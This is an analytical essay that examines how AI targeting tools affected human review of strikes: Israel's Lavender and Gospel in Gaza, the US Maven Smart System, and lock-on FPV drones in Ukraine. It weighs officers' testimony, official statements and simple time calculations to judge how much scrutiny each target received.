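About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of these names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. Commanders then allowed officers to adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. For junior militants, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, reviewed dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

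Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight hours a day could finish in under three days. At ten minutes per name, the same officers would need 77 days. Nobody has shown that officers reviewed every name, and the length of the list changed from day to day. But to use such a list within weeks, a force would have had to keep the checks short or assign many more people to them.

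At 20 seconds each, B. needed only 20 minutes to check sixty names. Unless other duties filled the rest of his shift, he could have spent much longer on each name and stopped at 20 seconds because the procedure required no more. Beyond this check, permission to bomb depended on an estimate of civilian deaths, and someone had to locate the man and choose a weapon.

Spending longer on the same check would have achieved little. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. An officer could not detect these mistakes by listening for a male voice, and would have needed to look at different evidence, such as recent calls or a photograph.

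The proportion of civilians on the list could also have been well above the 10 per cent error rate. That rate would mean 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were wrongly marked, but the sample behind it reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its armed wing. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included civil defence workers. B. said that staff lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of a militant at times brought in police officers and civil defence workers. A sample checked at one threshold can't establish the software's accuracy at a lower one.

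### More targets, not longer checks

This testimony supports the critics' view that the time saved by automation went into producing more targets rather than examining each one more closely. One officer told +972 Magazine that if an attack fell through, staff moved on because another 36,000 targets were waiting. A second officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, a decision he later came to see as serious. A member of the division that used the Gospel said that staff had no time to study a target in depth and felt judged by how many they produced.

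The military's own figures confirm that the pace of attacks rose. It reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 430 a day, compared with 1,500 in 11 days in 2021, about 136 a day. The total had passed 22,000 by mid-December, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for the US broadcaster NPR. Intelligence officers said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of worthwhile targets within weeks.

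It is uncertain how much of the increase came from software. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day in 2021. A lecturer interviewed by NPR gave a much lower estimate for the Gospel, about 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, which is still far faster than the old rate.

Where's Daddy made possible a kind of attack that the military could not previously have carried out on this scale. No team of analysts had been following thousands of junior militants by hand, so "time saved" is not quite the right description of the system's effect.

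Officers also did not reliably use the time between an alert and an attack to check that the target was still there. In the later part of the investigation, which Green Social Thought republished, one officer recalled learning at 8 p.m. that a target was at home. The air force bombed the house seven hours later, at 3 a.m. By then the man and his family had moved elsewhere, and two other families with children were in the building. Officers said that they sometimes confirmed a target's location again before an attack and sometimes assumed that he had not moved.

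For junior targets, the military also reportedly stopped checking whom it had killed. That saved more time but removed the most direct way to find out whether Lavender was still right nine times in ten.

### What the software did and what commanders permitted

Commanders made several of the most consequential choices the officers described. The table follows the officers' account.

| | What the software did | What commanders decided |
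|---|---|---|
| Who could be a target | Scored people by their resemblance to known militants | To include every rank, and which score was high enough |
| Checking a name | Nothing further | To require only confirmation that the target was male |
| Where to attack | Reported when a listed person reached home | To attack people at home, often without rechecking |
| Civilian deaths | Estimated how many people were in the house | How many deaths to accept |
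| Weapon | No reported role | To use unguided bombs on junior militants |

Two officers said that the military initially allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. It accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders. According to B., the limit for junior targets dropped to five after the first week and then rose again. B. said the lower limit made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was at home.

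The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* supports the broad outline of this testimony. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and they could rarely risk ten or more civilian deaths. A senior officer told the newspaper that the military leadership changed the rules on 7 October because it believed Israel's existence was at risk. According to +972 Magazine's sources, commanders let officers adopt Lavender's lists only about two weeks later, so reliance on those lists cannot explain why the rules changed.

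Software did affect how the limits worked in practice. According to the officers, it estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as five people. But families tend to leave together, so such a house would often contain either all ten or nobody. Under a limit of five, the software could clear an attack on a house with ten people inside, or more if displaced relatives had moved in. In earlier wars, staff had watched homes to see who was there. The officers said staff skipped this step in this war to save time.

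The number of strikes on homes depended on both the new rules and Lavender. The military would have had little use for the names of thousands of junior men under the old rules, because it could rarely have attacked them among their families. Without Lavender, it could not have identified many of the people the new rules permitted it to kill.

B. did not think more human judgement would necessarily have been better. He said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious because everyone in the targeting rooms had lost people on 7 October, and several officers described a desire for revenge. But people had chosen the threshold and the number of acceptable deaths in the same atmosphere, and a system that applied those choices without emotion would not have corrected them.

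### The Israeli military's reply

The military denies much of this account. In a statement published as The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people it may attack. It says its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target. It also says that most of its munitions are precision-guided. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the use of Lavender a few days after the investigation appeared.

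Critics called Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine", a label quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The Israeli military rejected outright any suggestion that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Most of the military's reply about how staff check targets describes what the rules require, but officers can do less than that. A directive may call for an independent examination while officers in a busy targeting room count a 20-second check as one. The military gave no figures for how long examinations took or how many names analysts rejected, although only it could provide them.

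The Israeli military also denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. That denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage, he described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranked the results and applied a threshold. He also said that people made the final decisions. Perhaps the military distinguishes between ranking people and identifying them, but the distinction matters little if officers must accept everyone who ranks above a certain level.

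### How far to believe the officers

The six officers may have agreed to talk because they disapproved of what they had seen, and outsiders cannot question them because they are anonymous. But some described their own part in killing civilians, which few people would invent, and one defended the reliance on Lavender for junior targets. Four of them gave the figure of 37,000 and three described the use of unguided bombs, while the 20-second figure appears to come from B. alone.

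Their accounts also conflict on timing. One officer said that a few weeks into the war, the military added everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking systems. Another, called E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, the bombing was ending around when commanders approved the use of Lavender's lists, so B.'s routine may have been brief or confined to certain targeting rooms.

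The military therefore likely used software to score people, and at least one senior officer likely checked each name for only a few seconds. It is unproven whether this was normal across the military. The officers' account differs from the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, in which Israeli personnel were reluctant to follow targeting software. The two are compatible if officers accepted Lavender's names because commanders told them to, whatever they thought of the software.

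The Washington Post published its own investigation in December 2024. According to the text carried by NZ Herald, two people familiar with the operation said that the Gospel rapidly refilled the target bank, which allowed the campaign to continue without interruption. A former military leader told the Post that image recognition had cut a week's work to 30 minutes, for example when searching years of satellite pictures for signs of a buried rocket launcher. The time saved in finding targets would leave analysts free to study them more closely if commanders wanted that.

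Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in a footnote to their West Point study. They write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They treat the wider controversy as outside their paper's scope and cite no other source on this point.

The footnote is weak evidence against the 20-second claim. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation describes vetting by an analyst and a senior officer, but for sites such as tunnels, and it does not give the time this took. The officers themselves said that commanders had accepted a 10 per cent error rate and dropped most checks because of it, so commanders' accepted confidence levels are not an alternative explanation. Kahn and colleagues may be right that operators had more than seconds available, as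 B.'s workload suggests, but those who had longer did not necessarily use it.

### Later disclosures and the missing records

Disclosures since then have revealed more about how much computing the military used than about the people using it. The Associated Press reviewed internal company data and found that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI reached nearly 200 times its pre-war level in March 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported. But that peak came months after the weeks B. described, and the usage total doesn't distinguish target selection from other work. In September 2025 Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to its cloud services, following reports that the unit had used them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

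Internal documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026 describe software on Israeli drones that detects and classifies targets, and passes tracking to another drone when the first loses sight of a target. This is much closer to the automatic tracking that supporters have in mind, because a camera stays on the target. The reported details do not include how long anyone spends deciding whether to attack.

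Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That conclusion concerns the quality of the information, not how long officers spent on it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the military has used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims without access to the military's systems. No court or official inquiry appears to have published a finding on how long officers spent on each name.

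If the military kept ordinary computer logs, they could settle much of the dispute. The most useful logs would record when each officer opened a name, which intelligence files or recordings they looked at, and when they approved or rejected the name. The logs would have to cover everyone who handled the name, because a 20-second confirmation is reasonable if another analyst has already spent an hour on the file. They would also need to include the threshold in force that day and the time of the last location check before the strike.

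The share of names that analysts rejected might be even more informative than the time they spent on each one. If about a tenth of Lavender's names were wrong, analysts who examined each one independently should have rejected several in every hundred. If the analysts rejected hardly anyone except women, B. described the check accurately, regardless of how long they spent on each file.

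## Exercises, official statements and reporting on the US Maven Smart System

US forces use the Maven Smart System to find targets, choose weapons for them and pass orders to the units that fire. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users. Current and former American officials have talked about Maven more openly than the Israeli military has about Lavender, but they have talked mostly about speed and staff numbers, and much less about how long anyone spends checking a target.

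### From a yellow box to an order

Suppose a drone films the truck-mounted launcher from the earlier example. Software recognises it as a possible target and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst checks the label. A user can then select the truck, and the software ranks the aircraft and artillery that could hit it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen.

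*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines the version of Maven that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop. It reports that the software sends strike requests up the chain of command for approval, which must come before the order. So people check the label, select the target, choose the weapon and approve the attack, while the software prepares the material for each decision.

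The first trial, in 2020, used management by consent. Software scanned satellite pictures and prompted soldiers to confirm that it had found a tank. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which carries the opening of a Bloomberg article, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher only after they agreed.

The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson later spent time with the people developing the system. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview published by Hendrix (2026), she said the developers' own decision cycle had people at six points. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. People still made the final decision to strike. Her count dates from 2023 and 2024, before the military added large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

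According to CSIS, the language models let staff question the system in ordinary English, suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The system has used Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has ordered its contractors to remove after a dispute with the company. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets in pictures. Suggesting courses of action belongs to the decision stage, for which Parasuraman and colleagues advised only moderate automation.

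Commanders also use Maven to decide what to look for. They can ask for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by importance. Klare reports that the system can produce new lists within minutes of reviewing the damage from a strike. An essay in War on the Rocks warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. A commander can refuse any target on the list but cannot consider one that the software left off unless someone else raises it.

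Some of the added speed can come without reducing scrutiny. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that users of such systems can reorganize their work so that steps happen at the same time instead of one after another. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to review a truck as a target and a weapons specialist needs ten minutes to choose a missile, working at the same time gets the strike ready ten minutes sooner without either of them having to hurry.

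### Cukor's estimate

Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, has made the strongest statement that automation frees time for judgement. In a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, he said that staff used to spend about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and the other 97 per cent collecting it.

On those figures, an analyst would have had about 14 minutes of an eight-hour shift for analysis. Software that halved the time spent collecting data would have increased that to a little over four hours.

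This is Cukor's estimate, not a measurement, and he was explaining why the military needed the programme he had built. But other accounts make the general picture believable. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and CSIS describes analysts consulting printouts from terminals in different places. The argument would also hold if the estimate were far off. If analysis had taken 20 per cent of the shift, halving the collection time would still have tripled the time left for analysis.

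The exact share of time spent on analysis matters much more once the number of targets rises. If software did all the collecting, staff who had spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis could handle about 33 times as many targets before the analysis time per target fell below its old level. Staff who had spent 20 per cent could handle only five times as many. A tenfold increase in targets would more than triple the analysis time per target in the first case and halve it in the second. Nobody has published a measurement of how staff spent their time before, so supporters and critics could agree on how much faster targeting has become and still disagree about whether each target gets more thought.

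Some of what Maven does is work that people weren't doing before. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded video that nobody watched. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images, so keeping up would have taken about 31,000 analysts. Using software to search images that would otherwise go unexamined doesn't save analysts time, and it may well create more work, because a person has to check each object the software finds.

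### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, identifying them, filtering out any they could not lawfully attack, ranking the rest and assigning them to units. They began with simple simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets.

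Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the US targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. This comparison is the clearest evidence that a force can use automation to cut staff, one of the options set out earlier. The effect on the time spent on each target is less clear.

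As a rough calculation from Cukor's estimate, if the 2,000 people had spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, they would have done the work of 60 full-time analysts. The 20 people could have done the work of at most 20, even if the software had taken over all their other tasks. If both cells handled the same number of targets, human analysis per target would have fallen by at least two-thirds.

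This result is unreliable because Cukor was not describing the 2003 cell, many of its 2,000 members may never have analysed anything, and some of their analysis may have been duplicate work. But it shows that the figures each side prefers to cite can both be true. Each of the 20 people could have spent far more of the day on judgement than before, while each target received less human judgement in total.

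The comparison also concerns efficiency rather than accuracy, since a cell can be as fast as its predecessor and make more or fewer mistakes. Practice targets on a range do not include civilian sites next to military ones, such as a school beside a naval base.

The exercises gave soldiers a chance to find faults. They once noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Probasco describes a regular 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback, a more systematic way to find a tool's weaknesses than waiting for an inquiry into a mistaken strike. The participants probably knew Maven's weak points better than most of the tens of thousands of people who have started using it since.

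Army leaders wanted a much higher volume of decisions. They hoped that units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Shared equally among 20 people, that would be 50 decisions an hour each, or 72 seconds per decision. Firing units across a battlefield would have more than 20 people between them, so this is not a forecast of how long each would get. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged the developers by how efficient targeting became, which gave them little reason to build in time to reconsider decisions.

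### Accept, accept, accept

The best-known figure on one person's pace usually comes from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, in which an officer could reportedly sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. The average time per target fell from 120 seconds to 45. At the faster pace, he could have signed off 30 targets in under 23 minutes and spent the remaining 37 rechecking the difficult ones, but he used that time to sign off another 50.

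Supporters could reply that most of the old 120 seconds went on collecting information. If this officer spent only Cukor's 3 per cent of that time thinking, he thought about each target for less than four seconds, and 45 seconds would be a great improvement. But that depends on how he used the 45 seconds, and he reportedly described his work with Maven as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

GZERO Media (2026) gives Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who may be the same man. He was sceptical at first but changed his mind, and found himself clicking "accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. If this account is accurate, looking at each target for longer would not have helped him much.

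His clicks probably did not give final permission to attack. In the sequence described above, somebody selects a weapon and a commander approves the strike after a detection is accepted, so others could still have caught a mistake. But once one officer has accepted a label, it looks more trustworthy to the next officer, who may not know that the first check took a few seconds.

Such a run of acceptances is more worrying if the software was often wrong. According to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, US military tests as of 2024 found that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. If the same rate had applied to the 80 targets on the officer's screen, he should have rejected about 32 of them every hour. The rate may not have applied, because the tests may also have counted objects the software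 missed, which would lower its score without adding false targets to the screen. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, gave the system a "C" in 2024. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since.

Special operators in Somalia found Maven's first algorithms useless and disconnected them, according to a Lawfare review of Manson's book. The software examined each frame of video separately, so the boxes it drew around objects flickered on and off, and there were so many that they distracted the people watching. The Maven team sent someone experienced with drone video to work alongside the analysts and adjust the display. Opinion began to change when an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the analysts had missed.

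The analysts in Somalia were right to ignore a bad tool, and later had reason to trust a better one. They could also check the software against the drone video, and see when it was wrong and when it had found something they had missed. The artillery targeter also went from doubt to acceptance, but if he could not see why the software had flagged a target, he had much less reason to trust it.

### A thousand targets in a day

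In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson put the total at about 6,000 after ten days and about 12,000 by early April. After three weeks, the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS figure cited in the AFP report *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026).

Central Command, which ran the campaign, has said it used AI tools, and Manson has reported that Maven was among them. It is uncertain how much difference Maven made. Manson cautioned that the first day's total was not necessarily the result of AI, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance with AFP.

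An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the US government, made the boldest claim. The official told Manson (2026, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*) that the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, and that image recognition raised this to 1,000 and language models to 5,000.

It's unclear what kind of capacity these figures describe. Manson writes of targets that the military could "hit", while GZERO Media writes of targets that the system could "process", which requires no bombs or aircraft. Either way, the campaign in Iran, at 300 to 500 targets a day, used only 6 to 10 per cent of the claimed maximum. Something other than software must have limited the pace, perhaps the supply of weapons and aircraft or the number of targets worth attacking. Staff could in principle have used the spare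 capacity to check each target more thoroughly, though no official has said that they did.

Critics often turn the first day's total into a time per decision. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves roughly 86 seconds for each. The division is correct, but the answer is how often the whole force struck a target, not how long anyone looked at one. A hospital where a baby is born every hour does not limit labour to an hour. The time available for each target depends on how many people review targets at once:

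| People reviewing at any one time | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 400 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3 minutes 36 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 6 hours |

The times in the table apply if one person reviews each target and reviewers have no other duties. If three people review every target in turn, each has a third of the time shown. Even so, a cell as large as Scarlet Dragon's, staffed around the clock, could have given each of the first day's targets nearly half an hour of someone's attention.

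The 86 seconds would be a real limit if the same commander had to approve every strike personally, working for 24 hours without sleep. In practice, several people usually hold authority for different kinds of target, and one person can approve a batch of strikes in a single plan.

Many of the first day's targets were also probably fixed sites that staff had studied before the war. Staff could have spent weeks studying a missile base that was counted among that day's targets. But Manson expected that many targets in the campaign were moving or newly found, and staff would have had to review those before they were likely to move. An average over both kinds would hide the hurried cases, which matter most.

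The strike on the school in Minab suggests that preparation before a war does not guarantee a careful check either. The critics may well be right that some reviews were too short, but they need evidence about the reviews themselves, which the strike rate does not provide.

### Who makes the final decision

On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, wrote on X that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could turn processes that used to take hours or even days into seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote both sentences at the start of their paper.

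Both can be true. Cooper did not say which processes now take seconds. He is describing the benefit Cukor had in mind if he means bringing together pictures and reports from nine systems, but what the critics fear if he means examining a target. Even a commander who approves a strike in two seconds has made the final decision.

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, gives a fuller defence in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). He calls it a misunderstanding that people approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. He writes that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the proposed strike and commanders decide, and that Army doctrine makes the commander the final authority. Three separate checks are much better than one, but the article, like the Israeli military's reply about Lavender, describes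 what staff are supposed to do and gives no figures for what they did.

Fecteau also shares part of the critics' concern. He thinks a machine's recommendation can seem certain, which encourages people to confirm the model's logic when they should be challenging it. Manson goes further, arguing that commanders are losing their ability to cross-check because the work behind their decisions now moves so fast. Neither Fecteau nor Manson offers measurements. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* concludes that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

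Manson told Hendrix in April 2026 that the military would need to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to confirm each target. It may have the records to do so. People familiar with Maven told her that the system tags every piece of data, so an investigator could trace a decision from beginning to end. A paper file passed between nine separate systems would be much harder to reconstruct. Automation could therefore make people more accountable, even where they do less of the work.

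But someone with the right clearance has to check the tags, which record what happened on the system. Manson found that companies do not have a full view of how the military uses their tools on classified networks, so neither Palantir nor Anthropic can be relied on to notice if officers stop rejecting anything. The military would have to check for this itself or let an outside body do it. A tag may also record that an officer had a report open, but not whether the officer read it.

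War on the Rocks argues that, at this speed, armed forces should redesign their present reviews rather than try to preserve them. It suggests using AI to generate legal, ethical and strategic objections to each proposed strike, and to remind commanders of precedents and allies' concerns. Software could fill the challenger's role that the inspector general recommended after the Kabul strike and, unlike a small staff, could do so for every target.

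The proposal would work best against errors that show up in the data, such as an old database entry that a satellite picture contradicts. It would help less with errors that no source reveals, such as a mistake about what the containers in Ahmadi's car held. The officer would also need time to read the objections. At 45 seconds per target, reading a paragraph of counter-argument would take up much of the available time, and the officer would still have to decide which of the two programs was right.

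## Missiles and drones that track the target for the operator

Maven's users make their decisions before anyone fires, but some missiles and drones carry a camera that lets the operator keep watching the target after launch while software steers. These weapons are the most direct test of the claim that operators who can still see the target can choose how involved to be. To make that choice, operators need a working link to the weapon and enough time to use it, and jamming in Ukraine often deprives them of both.

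### Missiles that give the operator a choice

Spike is a family of guided missiles from Rafael, an Israeli state-owned company. According to FlightGlobal, a helicopter crew can fire one version, the Spike-ER, in three ways at targets up to 8 kilometres away. In the simplest, fire-and-forget, the gunner has nothing more to do after launch. In the second, the gunner locks on, launches, then watches the missile's camera feed over a fibre-optic link and can move the aim point. In the third, the gunner steers the missile. This is a clear example of adaptable automation, because the crew chooses how much of the task to automate.

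The longer-range Spike NLOS sends its video by encrypted radio. Army Technology reports that the operator can lock on before or after launch, so the missile can be launched before anyone has chosen its exact target. Mönch's *Enhanced Capabilities Include Salvo Control* reports that the operator of the newest generation can switch targets or abort in flight, and can control up to four missiles at once. Rafael's L-Spike 4X is a loitering munition, a weapon that can wait in the air before it attacks. NextGen Defense reports that it recognises targets automatically and that one operator can supervise four of them with "full decision authority". These descriptions come from the maker or repeat its claims, so they establish only what the design permits.

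Controlling four missiles at once makes it harder to call off any one of them. Suppose an operator launches four together, each 60 seconds from impact. The operator in the earlier example of stopping an attack needed 28 seconds to notice a problem, judge it and give a command. At that pace, an operator with full authority over all four missiles has time to do this for only two, and the other two will hit whatever they have locked on to. A loitering munition could ease the problem by circling until the operator is free, but only if it does not attack without the operator's consent.

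### Strikes that operators could have diverted

Operators must use the live picture and working link if these are to protect civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Precisely Wrong* (2009) examined missile strikes in Gaza between 27 December 2008 and 18 January 2009 that it attributed to Israeli drones. Six strikes killed at least 29 civilians, including children, according to Voice of America's *Rights Group*, and hit places including a bus station and a school. When it released the report, Human Rights Watch (2009) argued that Israel needed to explain the deaths because drone operators could see their targets clearly and divert missiles after launch. Israeli and Palestinian rights groups had counted 42 drone attacks that killed civilians, with 87 dead in all.

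The researchers interviewed victims and witnesses, examined the sites, collected missile debris and read medical records. Those methods can establish who died and what hit them, but not what the operator saw or how much guidance the operator left to the missile. Even the link to drones is open to dispute. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reported that the findings rested mainly on debris from Spike missiles, which Rafael says helicopters, infantry and ships can also fire. Some independent experts shared the Israeli military's doubts about the research. The military said it had complied with international law.

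In another account of strikes in Gaza, Human Rights Watch concluded that operators should have been able to hold their fire in every drone case it investigated. It inferred this from what the equipment allows. But as in Kabul, an operator who mistakes a civilian for a fighter has no reason to hold back, and a missile diverted into an empty field leaves no victims to interview. Human Rights Watch asked Israel to publish the drones' surveillance footage, which would have been the best evidence of what operators could see, but the military turned down its requests for a meeting.

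### How a pilot locks on in Ukraine

Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot flies, usually straight into the target, by watching live video from the drone's camera. Jamming drowns out the radio signals between pilot and drone, and hills and buildings can block them when the drone descends to attack. Lock-on software is meant to finish the attack when the signal is lost.

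CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, gives the best description of how this tracking works. With a widely used system called VGI-9, the pilot flies towards the target area while watching the video, with an enlarged view in the corner of the screen and readings that show how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the link starts to fail, the pilot can engage a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is through the jamming. After finding a target and confirming it by eye, the pilot activates lock-on, and the software flies the final approach.

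A module from a company called The Fourth Law works similarly. The pilot spots a truck and flips a switch, and a red square appears around it. One algorithm then follows the truck and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. The module costs about $50 to $100.

In both designs, the software takes over tracking and the pilot still selects the target, which is the division of labour that supporters of automation recommend. It is less clear what the pilot can do after lock-on. With VGI-9, a pilot who still has a link can make small corrections, for instance to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest, but this does not mean the pilot can cancel the attack. CSIS also says more generally that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions.

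Tracking software can also change the target by mistake. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris that nobody had decided to attack. If the drone had hit a car full of people instead, the tracking error would have had the same result as choosing the wrong target.

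Newer software may make this rarer. Simpler systems lock on to a patch of pixels, which shadows and trees can disguise, while The Fourth Law says its own system recognises the object. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* discusses two videos of supposedly automated Ukrainian strikes and suggests that these early drones might have held their last course after losing the link, rather than locked on to anything. One drone hit a car parked by a road in a town or village, and neither locking on nor holding course could have checked whose car it was.

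### Hits with and without lock-on

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, says the share rose from 20 to 80 per cent in one brigade that used his products. The article calls this result preliminary, and Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in it.

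The improvement would be much smaller for skilled pilots than for average ones. Front-line operators told CSIS that even highly skilled pilots hit their targets only 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so a rate of 70 to 80 per cent would mean 1.4 to 2.7 times as many hits. None of the figures comes from a controlled trial, and crews may have used the modules on easier targets. The Institute for the Study of War quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and had particular trouble following moving targets. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

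A "hit" also means only that the drone reached its target. If a pilot mistakes a civilian van for a military one and the software tracks it until impact, the attack still counts as a hit.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how long pilots take to choose a target, with or without lock-on. A crew that launches eight drones a day would score about one hit at a 15 per cent hit rate and six at 75 per cent. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so crews are more likely to use the saved effort to attack more than to fly less. Developers told the Kyiv Independent that they hoped to free pilots' attention to make up for Russia's advantage in manpower, which the newspaper puts at about three to one. Azhnyuk wants full autonomy, which he thinks could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces by a hundred.

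More reliable hits may also mean that pilots get fewer looks at each target. CSIS says that crews can often achieve their aim with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Each additional drone gave a pilot another chance to see the target and notice if it was the wrong one, unless jamming cut the video feed too early.

The people choosing targets may change too. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which opens the job to many more soldiers. But the software does not improve their ability to judge what is on the screen, so a soldier might learn to lock on to a truck in half an hour and still be unable to tell a military supply truck from a civilian van.

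### Fifteen seconds

According to Kyiv Post, the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones says its module can track a stationary target from up to 500 metres away while the drone flies at up to 120 kilometres an hour. From 500 metres, a drone would reach the target in 15 seconds at that speed, or 30 seconds at half that speed.

Operators have less time when the target is moving. TAF claims that the module can track moving targets from up to 150 metres away and at up to 60 kilometres an hour, which is apparently the target's speed. At those limits, a drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour would hit a vehicle after 3 seconds if the vehicle were driving straight towards it and after 9 seconds if it were driving straight away.

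Fifteen seconds may be enough for a pilot who is already watching to call off the strike. Suppose a child steps out from behind the truck, and the pilot needs 2 seconds to notice, 2 to decide and 1 to give the command. CSIS puts signal delays at two to three seconds, so with 3 more for the delay, the total is 8. The pilot can then save the child only if the child appears in the first 7 seconds, before the drone has covered half of the 500 metres.

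These figures assume that the link holds until impact, but the module exists because it often doesn't. CSIS reports that Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres, and that lock-on lets a pilot mark the target from outside this zone. The pilot can call off the attack only until the drone enters it:

time with a working link = (distance at lock-on − reach of the jammer) / speed

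The table assumes a speed of 120 kilometres an hour and a stationary target with the jammer beside it.

| Distance at lock-on | No jamming | Jammer reaches 200 m | Jammer reaches 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 9 s | 3 s | None |
| 500 m | 15 s | 9 s | 6 s |
| 1,000 m | 30 s | 24 s | 21 s |
| 2,000 m | 60 s | 54 s | 51 s |

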